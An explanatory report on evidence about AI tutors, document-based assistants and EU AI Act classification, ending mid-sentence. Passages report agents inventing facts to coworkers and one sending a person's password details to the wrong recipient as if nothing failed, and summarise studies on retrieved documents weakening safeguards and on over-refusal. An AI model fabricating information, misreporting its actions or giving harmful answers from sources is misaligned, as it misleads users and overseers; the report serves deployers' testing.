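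The Harvard physicist Gregory Kestin gave his tutor, PS2 Pal, the feedback notes he had planned to use in class. According to KQED, he also told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. His paper, "AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning", describes a trial that compared PS2 Pal with *active learning*, in which students solve problems with classmates while the lecturer gives feedback. Both groups worked on the same activities. Active learning is a more demanding comparison than an ordinary lecture, but Contractor and Reyes point out that the students chose how long to spend on the task, so the result combines the effects of the tutor and study time.

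In other trials, a person reviewed the model's messages before pupils saw them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports one such trial, run by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. Over seven weeks, a pupil who got the first question in a unit wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. In a random share of the chats, LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching, drafted the messages, and a qualified teacher approved, edited or replaced each one.

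| Support | Same question right on second try (%) | Any later question in the unit right (%) | First question of the next unit right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4 | 86.8 | 56.2 |
| Human tutor | 91.2 | 94.9 | 60.7 |
| LearnLM with a human reviewer | 93.0 | 95.4 | 66.2 |

The last column is the most interesting because it measures whether pupils could apply what they had learned to something new. Pupils scored 5.5 points better there with LearnLM than with human tutors, but the plausible range ran from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The same pupils had both kinds of chat, so the trial couldn't measure the effect of using LearnLM alone for months. The companies that made the model and the platform ran the trial, and they describe it as exploratory.

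In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested a language model that helps human tutors, while pupils talk only to the tutor. The tutor can press a button for suggestions on what to say next, based on how experienced teachers reason about a pupil's mistake. The researchers randomly assigned 783 online tutors to work with or without the button, and followed 1,013 American pupils, mostly from poorer families, for about seven weeks. Pupils had to pass a short test before moving on to the next lesson. They passed it in 66 per cent of sessions if the tutor had the button and 62 per cent if not. For the tutors with the lowest ratings, the rates were 65 and 56 per cent.

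That is a good return on about $20 per tutor a year. But the researchers originally planned to judge the tool by year-end mathematics scores, which did not improve significantly. Most pupils kept switching between tutors with and without the tool, so an improvement would have been hard to detect.

The best 2026 evidence on lasting results comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), which measured learning mainly through supervised paper exams. It compared courses that used AI tools designed by the instructor with courses that didn't, based on how much each group's results changed from earlier classes. The AI courses gained 0.32 standard deviations, with a range of 0.06 to 0.59, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile.

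*StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an entrance exam for postgraduate study. The AI tutors planned the lessons and wrote the practice problems with little guidance from people. "Equivalent" here means that the gains differed by no more than 0.25 standard deviations, a margin that is most of the size of the effect in the 19-university trial. One kind of tutor could therefore be noticeably better than the other and the two would still count as equivalent.

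None of these numbers can safely be used to predict results at a particular school. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated review of research on AI in mathematics teaching, includes a study of 29 primary pupils with a gain of 1.87 standard deviations and one of 86 secondary pupils with a loss of 0.40. The combined figure for the Turkish trial, which had 943 participants, is 0.03. Very large effects in very small studies usually shrink when researchers repeat the studies on a larger scale.

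### Which part of the design helps?

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in several ways at once, so the Turkish trial, which people often cite as evidence for restricting a tutor, doesn't isolate the effect of restriction. The other successful designs also combined several changes.

| System | Holds back answers | Material from teachers | A person checks what the pupil sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | No | No | No |
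| GPT Tutor | Yes | Solutions and common mistakes for each problem | No |
| PS2 Pal | Until the student has tried | Feedback notes for the class | No |
| LearnLM with Eedi | Yes | Explanations of each mistake | Yes |
| Tutor CoPilot | Suggests questions and hints to the tutor | Strategies from experienced teachers | Yes |

The working paper on the Turkish trial reports that, on problems GPT Base always got right, its users improved in practice sessions by about as much as GPT Tutor's users did (36 and 34 marks out of 100). So the teachers' solutions, which stopped the model from making mistakes, probably account for most of GPT Tutor's lead in those sessions. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023, so an open chatbot might now help pupils just as much during practice. I wouldn't expect that to protect exam scores, because a pupil can copy a correct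 answer as easily as a wrong one. Holding back answers is the more likely reason that GPT Tutor's users avoided a drop in exam scores.

GPT Tutor's prompt also told the model not to discuss anything unrelated to the problem. GPT Base had no such rule, but the laptops opened only the chat tool and a teacher was in the room, so pupils had little opportunity to go off topic. The trial can't show what this topic limit contributed. To find out, researchers would have to give some pupils GPT Tutor without that instruction. They could test the teachers' solutions and the rule about answers in the same way.

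The effect of human review is just as hard to isolate, because the LearnLM trial had no group that received the drafts unchecked. Teachers left 74 per cent of the drafts unchanged, which is reassuring, but they changed the rest, and the pupils' results reflect those changes. The trial didn't test what happens when a school uses a similar tutor without teachers checking its drafts.

### Wrong explanations and too many questions

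The LearnLM trial found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or 0.14 per cent. At that rate, a class of thirty pupils who each received twenty messages in a lesson would get a little under one wrong message between them. No More Marking calls this rate extremely impressive, but notes that the trial gives no error rate for the human tutors, and that a textbook or older tutoring software can have an error rate close to zero.

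The true rate may be higher. The tutors looked for errors by rechecking the messages they had edited or rewritten, so they would probably not have found mistakes in messages they had approved. LearnLM also had the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misunderstanding behind it. It could well do worse without that material, or in a subject like history, where many questions have no single right answer.

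Reviewers corrected LearnLM's pace much more often than its facts. About 44 per cent of their edits were meant to avoid exasperating the pupil, typically because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood. Chemistry students had a similar complaint in *Development and Implementation of an AI Tutor To Scaffold Problem-Solving*. One said that when they were confused, the tutor "just kept prompting me to think". The tutor also insisted on its own order of steps when a student's order would have worked too.

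An AI tutor can give too little help as well as too much. A frustrated pupil can get the answer from an ordinary chatbot instead, which defeats the purpose of the restriction. A sensible rule would let the tutor show a full worked solution after the pupil has made a few honest attempts, then set a similar problem for the pupil to solve alone.

### Studying less

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, 2026) looked for signs of dependence in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics course. It compared word problems, which pupils can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems they answer by drawing on an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after the release of ChatGPT, the time spent learning from word problems fell by 26.9 per cent among college students, 31.3 per cent among high school students and 9.0 per cent among middle school students. It did not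 detectably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds.

Both researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The study is observational, so something other than AI may have affected the two kinds of problem differently. But the comparison with graph problems rules out many other explanations, such as a general loss of interest in homework. The paper also links the change to weaker knowledge afterwards.

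These students were using ordinary chatbots that their course didn't control. A school can't fix that by restricting its own tutor, but it can set some practice in class, as the Turkish trial did, and base grades on work that pupils do without help. It should also use that work to judge the tutor, since practice scores rise even when pupils are copying.

### Who benefits?

Both Turkish tutors narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker pupils during practice sessions, but the gap returned in the exam. A school that looked only at practice scores could believe its weakest pupils were catching up and stop giving them other help.

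An AI tutor could also suit some pupils better than others. Human tutors using Tutor CoPilot said its suggestions were sometimes "too smart" for the children's age and needed simplifying. A pupil who reads poorly would find the same sentences even harder, and one working alone with an AI tutor would have no one to reword them. Schools need results broken down by group. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a set of randomised trials of the science tutor Medly in England, was designed to test whether Medly's effect differs for disadvantaged pupils.

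A tutor may reply differently to pupils with different names or ways of writing, and an average score won't show this. A school can check fairly easily by sending the tutor the same wrong answer many times, changing only the name or the fluency of the English, and comparing the hints. It should also compare how soon the tutor supplies the answer, because treating a pupil as less able might show up there first.

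Restricting what an AI tutor can do may itself help disadvantaged pupils. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentor for these pupils that couldn't do their work for them and followed set rules on safety and on when to involve a person. The paper found that this design could help students manage their own learning, and it suggests that the rules and setting may matter more than the choice of model.

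### Pupils' data

Children may mention their families, health and friends while they work with an AI tutor. The model usually runs on another company's computers, so those remarks leave the school. Tutor CoPilot replaced the names of pupils and tutors before sending anything to an outside model, and sent only the most recent part of each conversation.

Wang and colleagues admit that this doesn't make a pupil anonymous. An email address, a phone number or a story about a brother's accident can still identify someone. Sending less of the conversation reveals less about the pupil, but in early tests with between five and ten messages of context, tutors preferred the suggestions that used more. LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions, which is good for privacy, but one teacher in that trial missed being able to greet a returning pupil by name and added such touches herself.

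For a mathematics tutor, I think the school should send the model less data, even if its hints get slightly worse. The model needs the exercise and the pupil's working, but rarely last month's conversation. Ordinary software can keep a list of the topics a pupil finds difficult without storing what the pupil said. The contract should also forbid the supplier to train models on the conversations.

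### A pupil who mentions self-harm

Suppose a fourteen-year-old working on fractions at nine in the evening tells her school's AI tutor that she has been cutting herself. Her message has nothing to do with mathematics, but it is far more important than the lesson.

*A flat refusal* would only remind the pupil to stick to mathematics. GPT Tutor's published prompt encourages this response because its topic limit makes no exception for distress. A well-trained model may ignore the limit and reply kindly, but the school would then be relying on the model to break its rules. Replying with another question, as a tutor does when a pupil makes a mistake, would be little better.

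*A scripted referral* shows the student a message that a counsellor wrote in advance. The counsellor might say that the school takes this seriously, give a crisis line number, and urge her to speak to an adult she trusts. The wording is fixed, so the model can't invent a phone number or give harmful advice. The message appears at any hour, but if she closes the window, no one at school will know that she may need help.

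*An alert to staff* lets somebody know that a pupil may be in trouble, but only if a particular person is responsible for reading alerts. The school also has to decide what happens at night. Alerts reduce the pupil's privacy, and pupils who learn that teachers may read their messages might stop writing about their troubles. An automatic email to parents could put a child at risk if the trouble is at home, so the alert should go to trained staff, who can decide whom to tell.

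An alert also depends on software that recognises such messages, and disclosures are rare. Suppose 1,000 pupils at a school each send 50 messages a week, and five of those 50,000 messages are real disclosures. A detector that catches 90 per cent of disclosures and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless messages would flag four or five disclosures a week, along with about 50 harmless messages. One member of staff could read them all. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred, there would be about 500 false alarms a week, and staff would soon stop reading them carefully.

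The school can combine the last two responses and set a different threshold for each. The software can show the scripted message whenever there is any real doubt, and alert staff when the signs are stronger. Showing the message unnecessarily does little harm, since a pupil who wrote that fractions were killing him will read it and carry on. The message should say honestly whether someone at school will see what the pupil wrote, and when. The tutor shouldn't then return to fractions until the pupil chooses to.

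Protecting her data makes this slightly harder. If the system replaces names with codes before a message reaches the outside model, the model's output won't show which pupil is in danger. The school should either run the detector on its own side, before the names are removed, or have its software keep a protected list that matches each code to a pupil.

In the LearnLM trial, a qualified teacher would have read a distressed pupil's message before any reply went out, and in Tutor CoPilot the pupil would have been writing to a human tutor. The LearnLM audit found no harmful content in the model's drafts, but it did not test how the model handles a pupil in distress. A school that removes the human reviewer should run that test itself, sending the tutor disclosures that are blunt, misspelt, joking or hidden in a word problem, some of them late in a long lesson, along with harmless complaints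 about homework. At least one test should take place outside school hours, for example at nine in the evening, to check who responds to the alert.

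## How safe are assistants that answer from a set of documents?

GPT Tutor made fewer mistakes than an open chatbot partly because teachers had given it the correct solution to every problem. A document-based assistant also relies on material people supply, but that material may run to thousands of pages, and software has to pick out the relevant ones for each question.

An employee has good reason to trust an answer that seems to come from the company handbook, so a false answer can do more harm than an obvious guess would. The assistant can also give a true answer to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

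### How the assistant finds its answer

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, usually works in four steps:

1. Software splits the documents into passages, often a paragraph each.
2. An *embedding model* turns each passage into a *vector*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. When a user asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector. The software calculates how similar it is to each passage's vector and ranks the passages.
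4. The software puts the top few passages into the prompt together with the question, and the language model writes an answer from them.

Some systems rank passages by the words they share with the question instead, or combine both methods.

Suppose an employee asks, "How many days of holiday can I carry over?" and the question's vector is (0.6, 0.8). Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose also that the collection contains three passages.

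| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 policy: "Staff can carry over up to ten days of holiday." | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| 2026 policy: "A maximum of five days' untaken annual leave transfers to the following leave year." | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 |
| "The office closes on all public holidays." | (1, 0) | 0.60 |

All these vectors have length 1, so the similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) is the sum of the products. For the 2023 policy it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

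The outdated policy ranks first because its wording is closest to the employee's. If the software passes on only the best match, the assistant will answer "ten days" and can cite a genuine company document. If the software passes on the top two, the model can choose the newer policy, but only if the passages include their dates. Splitting the documents in step 1 may separate a passage from the date on its title page. The company can delete old policies from the collection, or label each passage with its date and status so that the software excludes withdrawn ones before ranking.

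### Four ways to get a wrong answer

| What goes wrong | Example | What the deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The right passage is missing | The handbook has no rule on carrying over leave after a long illness | Add the rule, and have the assistant admit when it finds none |
| The software retrieves the wrong passage | It picks the 2023 policy | Remove or label old documents, and improve the search |
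| The model misreads the passage | "Five days with a manager's approval" becomes "five days" | Show the passage beside the answer, and try a better model |
| The model answers from its own memory | It gives the usual rule in the country instead of the company's | Tell it to use only the passages, and test whether it does |

These failures look the same to the employee. To tell them apart, the deployer has to record which passages the model received for each answer.

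Some models answer from memory even when told to use only the documents they are given. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked models 445 harmless questions answerable from Wikipedia, but gave each model five random, irrelevant paragraphs and told it to use only those. A model that followed the instruction would have got almost nothing right. Phi-3 Medium still answered 28.8 per cent of the questions correctly and Llama-2 70B 21.1 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 0.3 per cent for Llama-3 8B. Correct answers are a bad sign here because a model that ignores its documents will also do so when its memory is wrong.

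### How often legal research tools were wrong

Lawyers were early customers for document assistants, and vendors made strong promises. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims on three commercial tools in the spring of 2024.

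The researchers put 202 questions to each tool and registered the questions publicly beforehand, so they couldn't pick ones that made a tool look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70, such as those about overturned cases, had answers that depended on the place or date. Thirty asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a mistaken assumption.

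People with legal training graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support what it said. An accurate answer to only part of the question still counted as correct. A refusal, or a correct answer without a source, counted as incomplete. When another grader independently marked a sample of 48 answers, the two grades matched 85 per cent of the time.

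| Tool | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | False or wrongly sourced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19 | 62 | over 17 |

GPT-4, which had no documents to consult, was wrong in 43 per cent of its answers, so retrieval did help. But much of the apparent safety of Ask Practical Law AI came from not answering. Among complete answers, nearly half of those from Ask Practical Law AI and the Westlaw tool contained a false claim or a bad source, compared with about a fifth of those from Lexis+ AI. The Westlaw tool also gave the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which left more room for mistakes and gave lawyers more to check.

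The errors included several kinds of failure from the handbook example. When the researchers asked about the opinions of a made-up judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI offered a real case decided by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues think the software retrieved the case because its text often used the word "judge" and one party was named William Luther. The Westlaw tool misread a Supreme Court decision about repaying fraudulent loans and reported the opposite of its ruling.

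Lexis+ AI also presented an overturned rule about searching cars as current law, and cited the decision that had overturned it. This is worse than the outdated holiday policy, because the tool had the newer document and still gave the old rule. In other answers, the Westlaw tool relied on overruled cases without citing them. The researchers suspect that the software hid citations to cases marked as bad law after the model had written its answer. If so, this safeguard removed citations that would have helped readers check the least reliable statements.

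### What the vendors objected to

The first version of the study covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, objected that Ask Practical Law AI answers from a collection of how-to guides and wasn't meant for general legal research. According to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), a law firm's knowledge officer tried one of the study's published examples in the Westlaw tool and got a correct answer.

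The objection was fair, but Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused their three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access. The Westlaw tool, which the company had called the right one for the job, gave false answers about twice as often as the tool it had objected to.

LexisNexis objected that the study defined hallucination too broadly, and said its own analysis had found a much lower rate. The company's promise covered only linked citations, which lead to real documents. But a real case that doesn't support the claim can mislead a lawyer as much as an invented one, and is harder to spot. LexisNexis also objected, more convincingly, that it had released a new version in late April 2024, after the researchers tested the old one.

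The error rates also depend on the mix of questions, and the researchers deliberately included difficult areas of law. That choice probably doesn't explain most of the errors, since the tools also did badly on ordinary research questions and did best on questions that contained a mistaken assumption.

These error rates are now more than two years old. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) still used them in February to compare legal tools, but noted that they came from May 2024. In April, LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advised caution because the study had tested older versions. A law firm shouldn't treat 17 or 33 per cent as the error rate of a tool it can buy today, but it has no reason to assume a rate near zero either. It could test the tool on fifty of its own past questions and have a lawyer check the sources.

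### New York City's chatbot for businesses

New York City gave a similar tool to shopkeepers and landlords, who may be less able than lawyers to recognise a doubtful answer. The city's MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft's AI service, launched in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions using information from the city's own web pages.

In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was advising people to break the law. It told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and shops they could refuse cash, although the city has required them to accept it since 2020. A business owner who trusted these answers could have lost money, like the passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot misinformed.

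The public reporting doesn't establish which failure caused the error. The rule on cash may have been missing from the collection, or the search may have missed it. The model may also have relied on its training instead of the documents, since shops in much of the United States are free to refuse cash. A local rule that differs from the general one is hard for any document assistant to get right, because the model's training data probably contains far more about the general rule.

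Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and said the city would fix it. In January 2026 The Markup reported that his successor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut it down. A warning label would have done little for users in the meantime, because people ask a chatbot about the law when they can't judge the answer themselves.

### Questions the documents can't answer

Suppose the employee asks whether she can carry over holiday while on probation, and the handbook doesn't cover this. The search will still return the carry-over policy, because it is very similar to the question. The model then has a passage that looks relevant but doesn't contain the answer.

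*ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025) tests language models with about 10,000 questions that the documents they are given don't answer. The researchers started with 2,000 news articles and had a language model list the facts in each one. They then hid some of the facts and had the model guess what they were. They kept only the guesses that the article didn't support and turned these into questions. For example, an article about American football injuries produced a question about why a team had picked a player years earlier, which the article never discussed.

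The table shows how often each model made clear that the article didn't contain the answer, instead of trying to answer.

| Model | Basic prompt (%) | With two examples (%) | With step-by-step reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 62.4 | 61.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 81.2 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.0 | 82.0 | 92.0 |

Peng and colleagues attribute the large models' gains in the last column to their reasoning ability. But the prompt used for that column also told the model to state explicitly when it couldn't answer from the document, and the basic prompt didn't. That instruction may account for much of the improvement, and a deployer can easily add it.

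An assistant that declines 92 per cent of unanswerable questions still invents some answers. If 100 of every 1,000 questions to a handbook assistant have no answer in the handbook, Llama 3.3 70B would try to answer about 29 of them with the basic prompt and 8 with the best one. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. The table covers only unanswerable questions, so a deployer has to check separately whether the assistant refuses questions that the handbook does answer.

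A deployer can't solve this problem by rejecting questions with low similarity scores, because a passage can score high by being about the same subject as the question, even if it doesn't contain the answer. The best search method in the study ranked the original article first out of all 2,000 for 56 per cent of the unanswerable questions, and in the top ten for 85 per cent.

The model's internal states may be more useful for recognising unanswerable questions. Peng and colleagues used them to train small classifiers, similar to the probes that check whether a request is on topic. With such a classifier, Llama 3.1 8B recognised unanswerable questions about as well as the 70-billion-parameter version did when asked whether a question could be answered.

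### When a workplace agent invents an answer

An assistant that can also send messages may pass on information it has made up to other people. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested agents doing simulated office work. They stopped each agent at a point where a mistake was likely, then gave everything it had received so far to different models to see what each would do next.

In one case, the agent had to ask a colleague, Huang Jie, for a list of people at a meeting. Huang Jie asked which department had organised the meeting, but the agent had no information about this. DeepSeek's chat model answered that it was the engineering department. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead asked the person who had set the task.

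On questions of this kind, the models invented answers or otherwise ignored the gap in their knowledge in 27 to 50 per cent of cases. The rate was 27 per cent for DeepSeek's chat model, 32 per cent for GPT-4o, 37 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. The DeepSeek figure is less certain because some cases were too long for the model to process. Small differences between models mean little, because the replies were graded by another language model that agreed with human graders only about three quarters of the time. All the models tested date from 2024 or 2025.

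Zhang and colleagues suggest that training for open conversation encourages models to fill gaps with something plausible. In an office, a coworker who receives such a reply may act on it and has no document to check it against. A company could require the agent to attach a source passage to every factual statement it sends, and use ordinary software to block messages without one. This wouldn't catch a misread passage, but it would make a wholly invented statement harder to send.

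### Do documents make a model less safe?

An assistant that answers accurately from its documents might still help someone do harm. An and colleagues found that using even a trusted collection of documents often increased this risk.

Researchers put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with the five most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, and used a safety classifier to judge the answers. Eight of the eleven models showed large increases in unsafe answers when given documents. For Llama-3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent.

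Harmful passages explain only a small part of the rise. About 95 per cent of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer to the question. The table separates the sets that did from those that did not.

| Model | Unsafe without documents (%) | Unsafe with harmless documents (%) | Unsafe with harmful documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
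| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |

A harmful document made an unsafe answer much more likely, but such documents were rare. As a result, 82 per cent of Llama-3 8B's unsafe answers were given when the documents were harmless. Gemma's good result is misleading because the model also refused 22 per cent of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, so it looked safe mainly because it was bad at using them.

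An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use. For example, it used a passage about police tracking cars by GPS to advise someone on evading pursuit. In other cases, it added dangerous knowledge of its own, despite an instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful questions asked without documents, but that this doesn't carry over to summarising sources, which the training doesn't cover. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

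### Which documents cause the problem?

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a follow-up from September, controlled the documents more carefully. It asked five open-weight models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. It gave each model no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or unrelated documents. The table shows how often the models answered the harmful questions correctly.

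| Model | No documents (%) | Answer included (%) | Same topic, no answer (%) | Unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |

Documents that contained the answer weakened every model's safeguards, just as a supplied passage can restore knowledge that a developer filtered out of a model. Related documents without the answer had a much smaller effect. The researchers also had three safety classifiers vote on the replies, instead of checking their accuracy. By this measure, the documents without the answer made Qwen clearly less safe than it was with no documents, and Phi slightly less safe. The other three models were about as safe as before, or safer.

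This supports only part of An and colleagues' finding. Harmless documents can make a model less safe, but whether they do depends on the model. The measured size of the effect may also depend on the choice of safety classifier, because An and colleagues used only one and the three in the newer study agreed only moderately. The newer study left out commercial models because its questions would have broken their terms of use, so it can't show how the leading products behave.

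Every model was safest when given unrelated documents, though often for a poor reason. Without documents, Phi-4 refused a question about causing fatal car accidents because the request was harmful. With unrelated documents, it refused because they were about gardening. A deployer who counts only refusals would miss this difference, and the model might answer once someone added a relevant document.

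### Does this apply to a company handbook?

Neither study used documents much like a closed company collection. Wikipedia covers almost every subject, including explosives and malware, so a harmful question nearly always retrieves a related passage. A handbook assistant given the same question would retrieve unrelated passages, such as rules on parking or sick pay. That is close to the test with unrelated documents, in which all five models were at their safest.

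Other companies have more reason to worry because their documents, such as a chemical manufacturer's safety manuals or a security team's reports on past attacks, could contain the answer to a harmful question or at least cover the same topic. An assistant that searches the web resembles the tests with Wikipedia even more closely. Some of the answers classed as "unsafe" in An and colleagues' study would be appropriate in the right setting. For example, the study's categories include legal advice, but a legal assistant is meant to help with legal questions.

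A deployer should therefore test the model together with its own documents and search software, and those tests should include hostile prompts. An and colleagues found that most jailbreaks they had developed against a model without documents failed once they added documents, so testing the model alone could also exaggerate a risk. Among the models they tested, those that were safest without documents were mostly still the safest with them, so a model's ordinary safety record is a reasonable place to start.

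### Who may read which document?

A completely accurate assistant can still leak confidential information. Suppose a company connects its assistant to all its shared files, and the search software uses an administrator's account that can open every file. If a junior employee asks what the head of sales earns, the software finds the pay review, and the model answers with the correct salary and a link to the review, which the employee doesn't have permission to open.

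An instruction never to reveal salaries is a weak defence, because the salaries are already in the model's input. An employee could get around it by asking for a summary of the pay review, or by asking whether the head of sales earns more than a certain amount. The company should limit access instead, by having the software search with the employee's own permissions, so that a pay review the employee can't open never reaches the model.

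This works better if the software checks permissions before it ranks the passages. If it ranks all the passages first and then removes those the employee isn't allowed to read, the top five could all disappear, and he would get no answer even if he was allowed to read the sixth. Checking permissions first also means that the assistant can't hint at a secret file by reporting that it found something it isn't allowed to show.

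Search software usually keeps its own copy of the passages and their permissions, and the copy can be out of date. If someone leaves the personnel department on Monday and the copy updates on Friday, she can query confidential files for four more days. Deleted documents can also remain in the copy. Old answers can remain too, if the system saves its reply to one person and reuses it for somebody else.

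Correct filtering also can't fix permissions that are too broad. Many companies have files that everyone can open but nobody has found, such as a spreadsheet of redundancies in a forgotten folder. Employees once had to know where to look for such a file, but an assistant finds it from a plain question. The company should check for overshared files before it connects the assistant. It should also control who can add or edit documents, because those people could plant false information or hidden instructions.

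An agent that sends messages also needs a check on the recipient. In one MIRAGE-Bench case, an agent had to contact two people about their passwords. It tried to switch from Mike's conversation to Mark's. The switch failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and sent Mark's details to Mike. The agent needed those details for the task, so the problem was not its permission to read them. Ordinary software could have compared the name in the message with the name on the conversation and blocked the message.

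A company can test its permissions without risking real secrets. It can put an invented project name in a file that only the personnel department may open, then ask the assistant about that project from an ordinary employee's account. The model can't know the name from its training, so any detail in the reply must have come from the file. The company should repeat the test after it removes someone's access, to see how long the old permission lasts.

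## How do laws treat a narrow purpose?

Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, most duties for a product depend on what it is for. If a company built two assistants from the same model and staff files, one to answer questions about holiday leave and one to rank employees for promotion, it would have far heavier duties for the second. California's law on companion chatbots depends more on what a chatbot can do, so a stated purpose offers less protection there.

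### Purposes, models and systems

Under the Act, a system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider intends, as shown by the provider's instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. A *reasonably foreseeable misuse* is a use outside that purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour, such as a pupil asking a mathematics tutor for a history essay. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* reproduces these definitions as amended.

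A *general-purpose AI model* shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its developer sells it. A *general-purpose AI system* is a product based on such a model that "has the capability to serve a variety of purposes". Putting a general model inside a mathematics tutor therefore doesn't change the model's legal status. The model's developer keeps the duties that, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, have applied to such models since 2 August 2025. It is less clear whether the tutor is a general-purpose AI system. If only a system prompt keeps it to mathematics, and it writes history essays when a user repeats the request, it arguably still has the capability to serve other purposes.

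Under the Act, a *provider* develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A company that builds a tutor on a rented model and sells it to schools is the tutor's provider, and a school that buys it is a deployer. The company that trained the model is the model's provider. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, explains that duties can apply at both levels. A school that builds its own tutor and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

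### When a mathematics tutor is high-risk

Apart from its bans, the Act's heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including education. The education uses are deciding admissions, evaluating what pupils have learned, assessing what level of education someone should get, and watching for cheating in tests. These uses are high-risk regardless of how many subjects a system covers. For example, software that marks only fractions tests is high-risk if the marks count towards a final grade.

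In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under the draft, assessment that leads to a grade or qualification makes a system high-risk as an evaluator of learning, but continuous feedback that helps a pupil improve does not. The table applies the draft and the examples in the Commission's *Education and vocational training* to different versions of the school's tutor.

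| What the tutor does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Gives hints and adjusts the difficulty of exercises | Not high-risk |
| Marks quizzes that count towards the final grade | High-risk |
| Writes a report with grades after each unit, which the teacher uses in setting final grades | High-risk |
| Recommends whether a new pupil joins the beginner or the advanced class | High-risk |
| Averages marks that teachers have already given | Exempt |

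The tutor would still be high-risk if a teacher approved every mark. In the Commission's view, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, and high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway.

The first row of the table is less certain than it looks. Annex III, which Limante (2026) quotes, covers the evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". An ordinary adaptive tutor works out what a pupil can do and uses that to pick the next exercise, which sounds a lot like steering. The Commission's draft guidelines leave these words out of their list of high-risk uses and treat steering mainly as an effect of formal assessment. That reading is sensible, since choosing the next fractions exercise has much smaller consequences than awarding a diploma. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle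 the question. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

A tutor that checks for distress raises a separate problem, because the EU AI Act bans systems that infer pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. A detector that checks a pupil's words for signs of self-harm is therefore probably lawful, and there is also a good case that the safety exception covers it. A tutor that infers boredom from typing rhythm to keep lessons lively is probably unlawful.

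### What counts as a narrow procedural task?

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise make high-risk. A provider can use the exemption if the system does one of four things:

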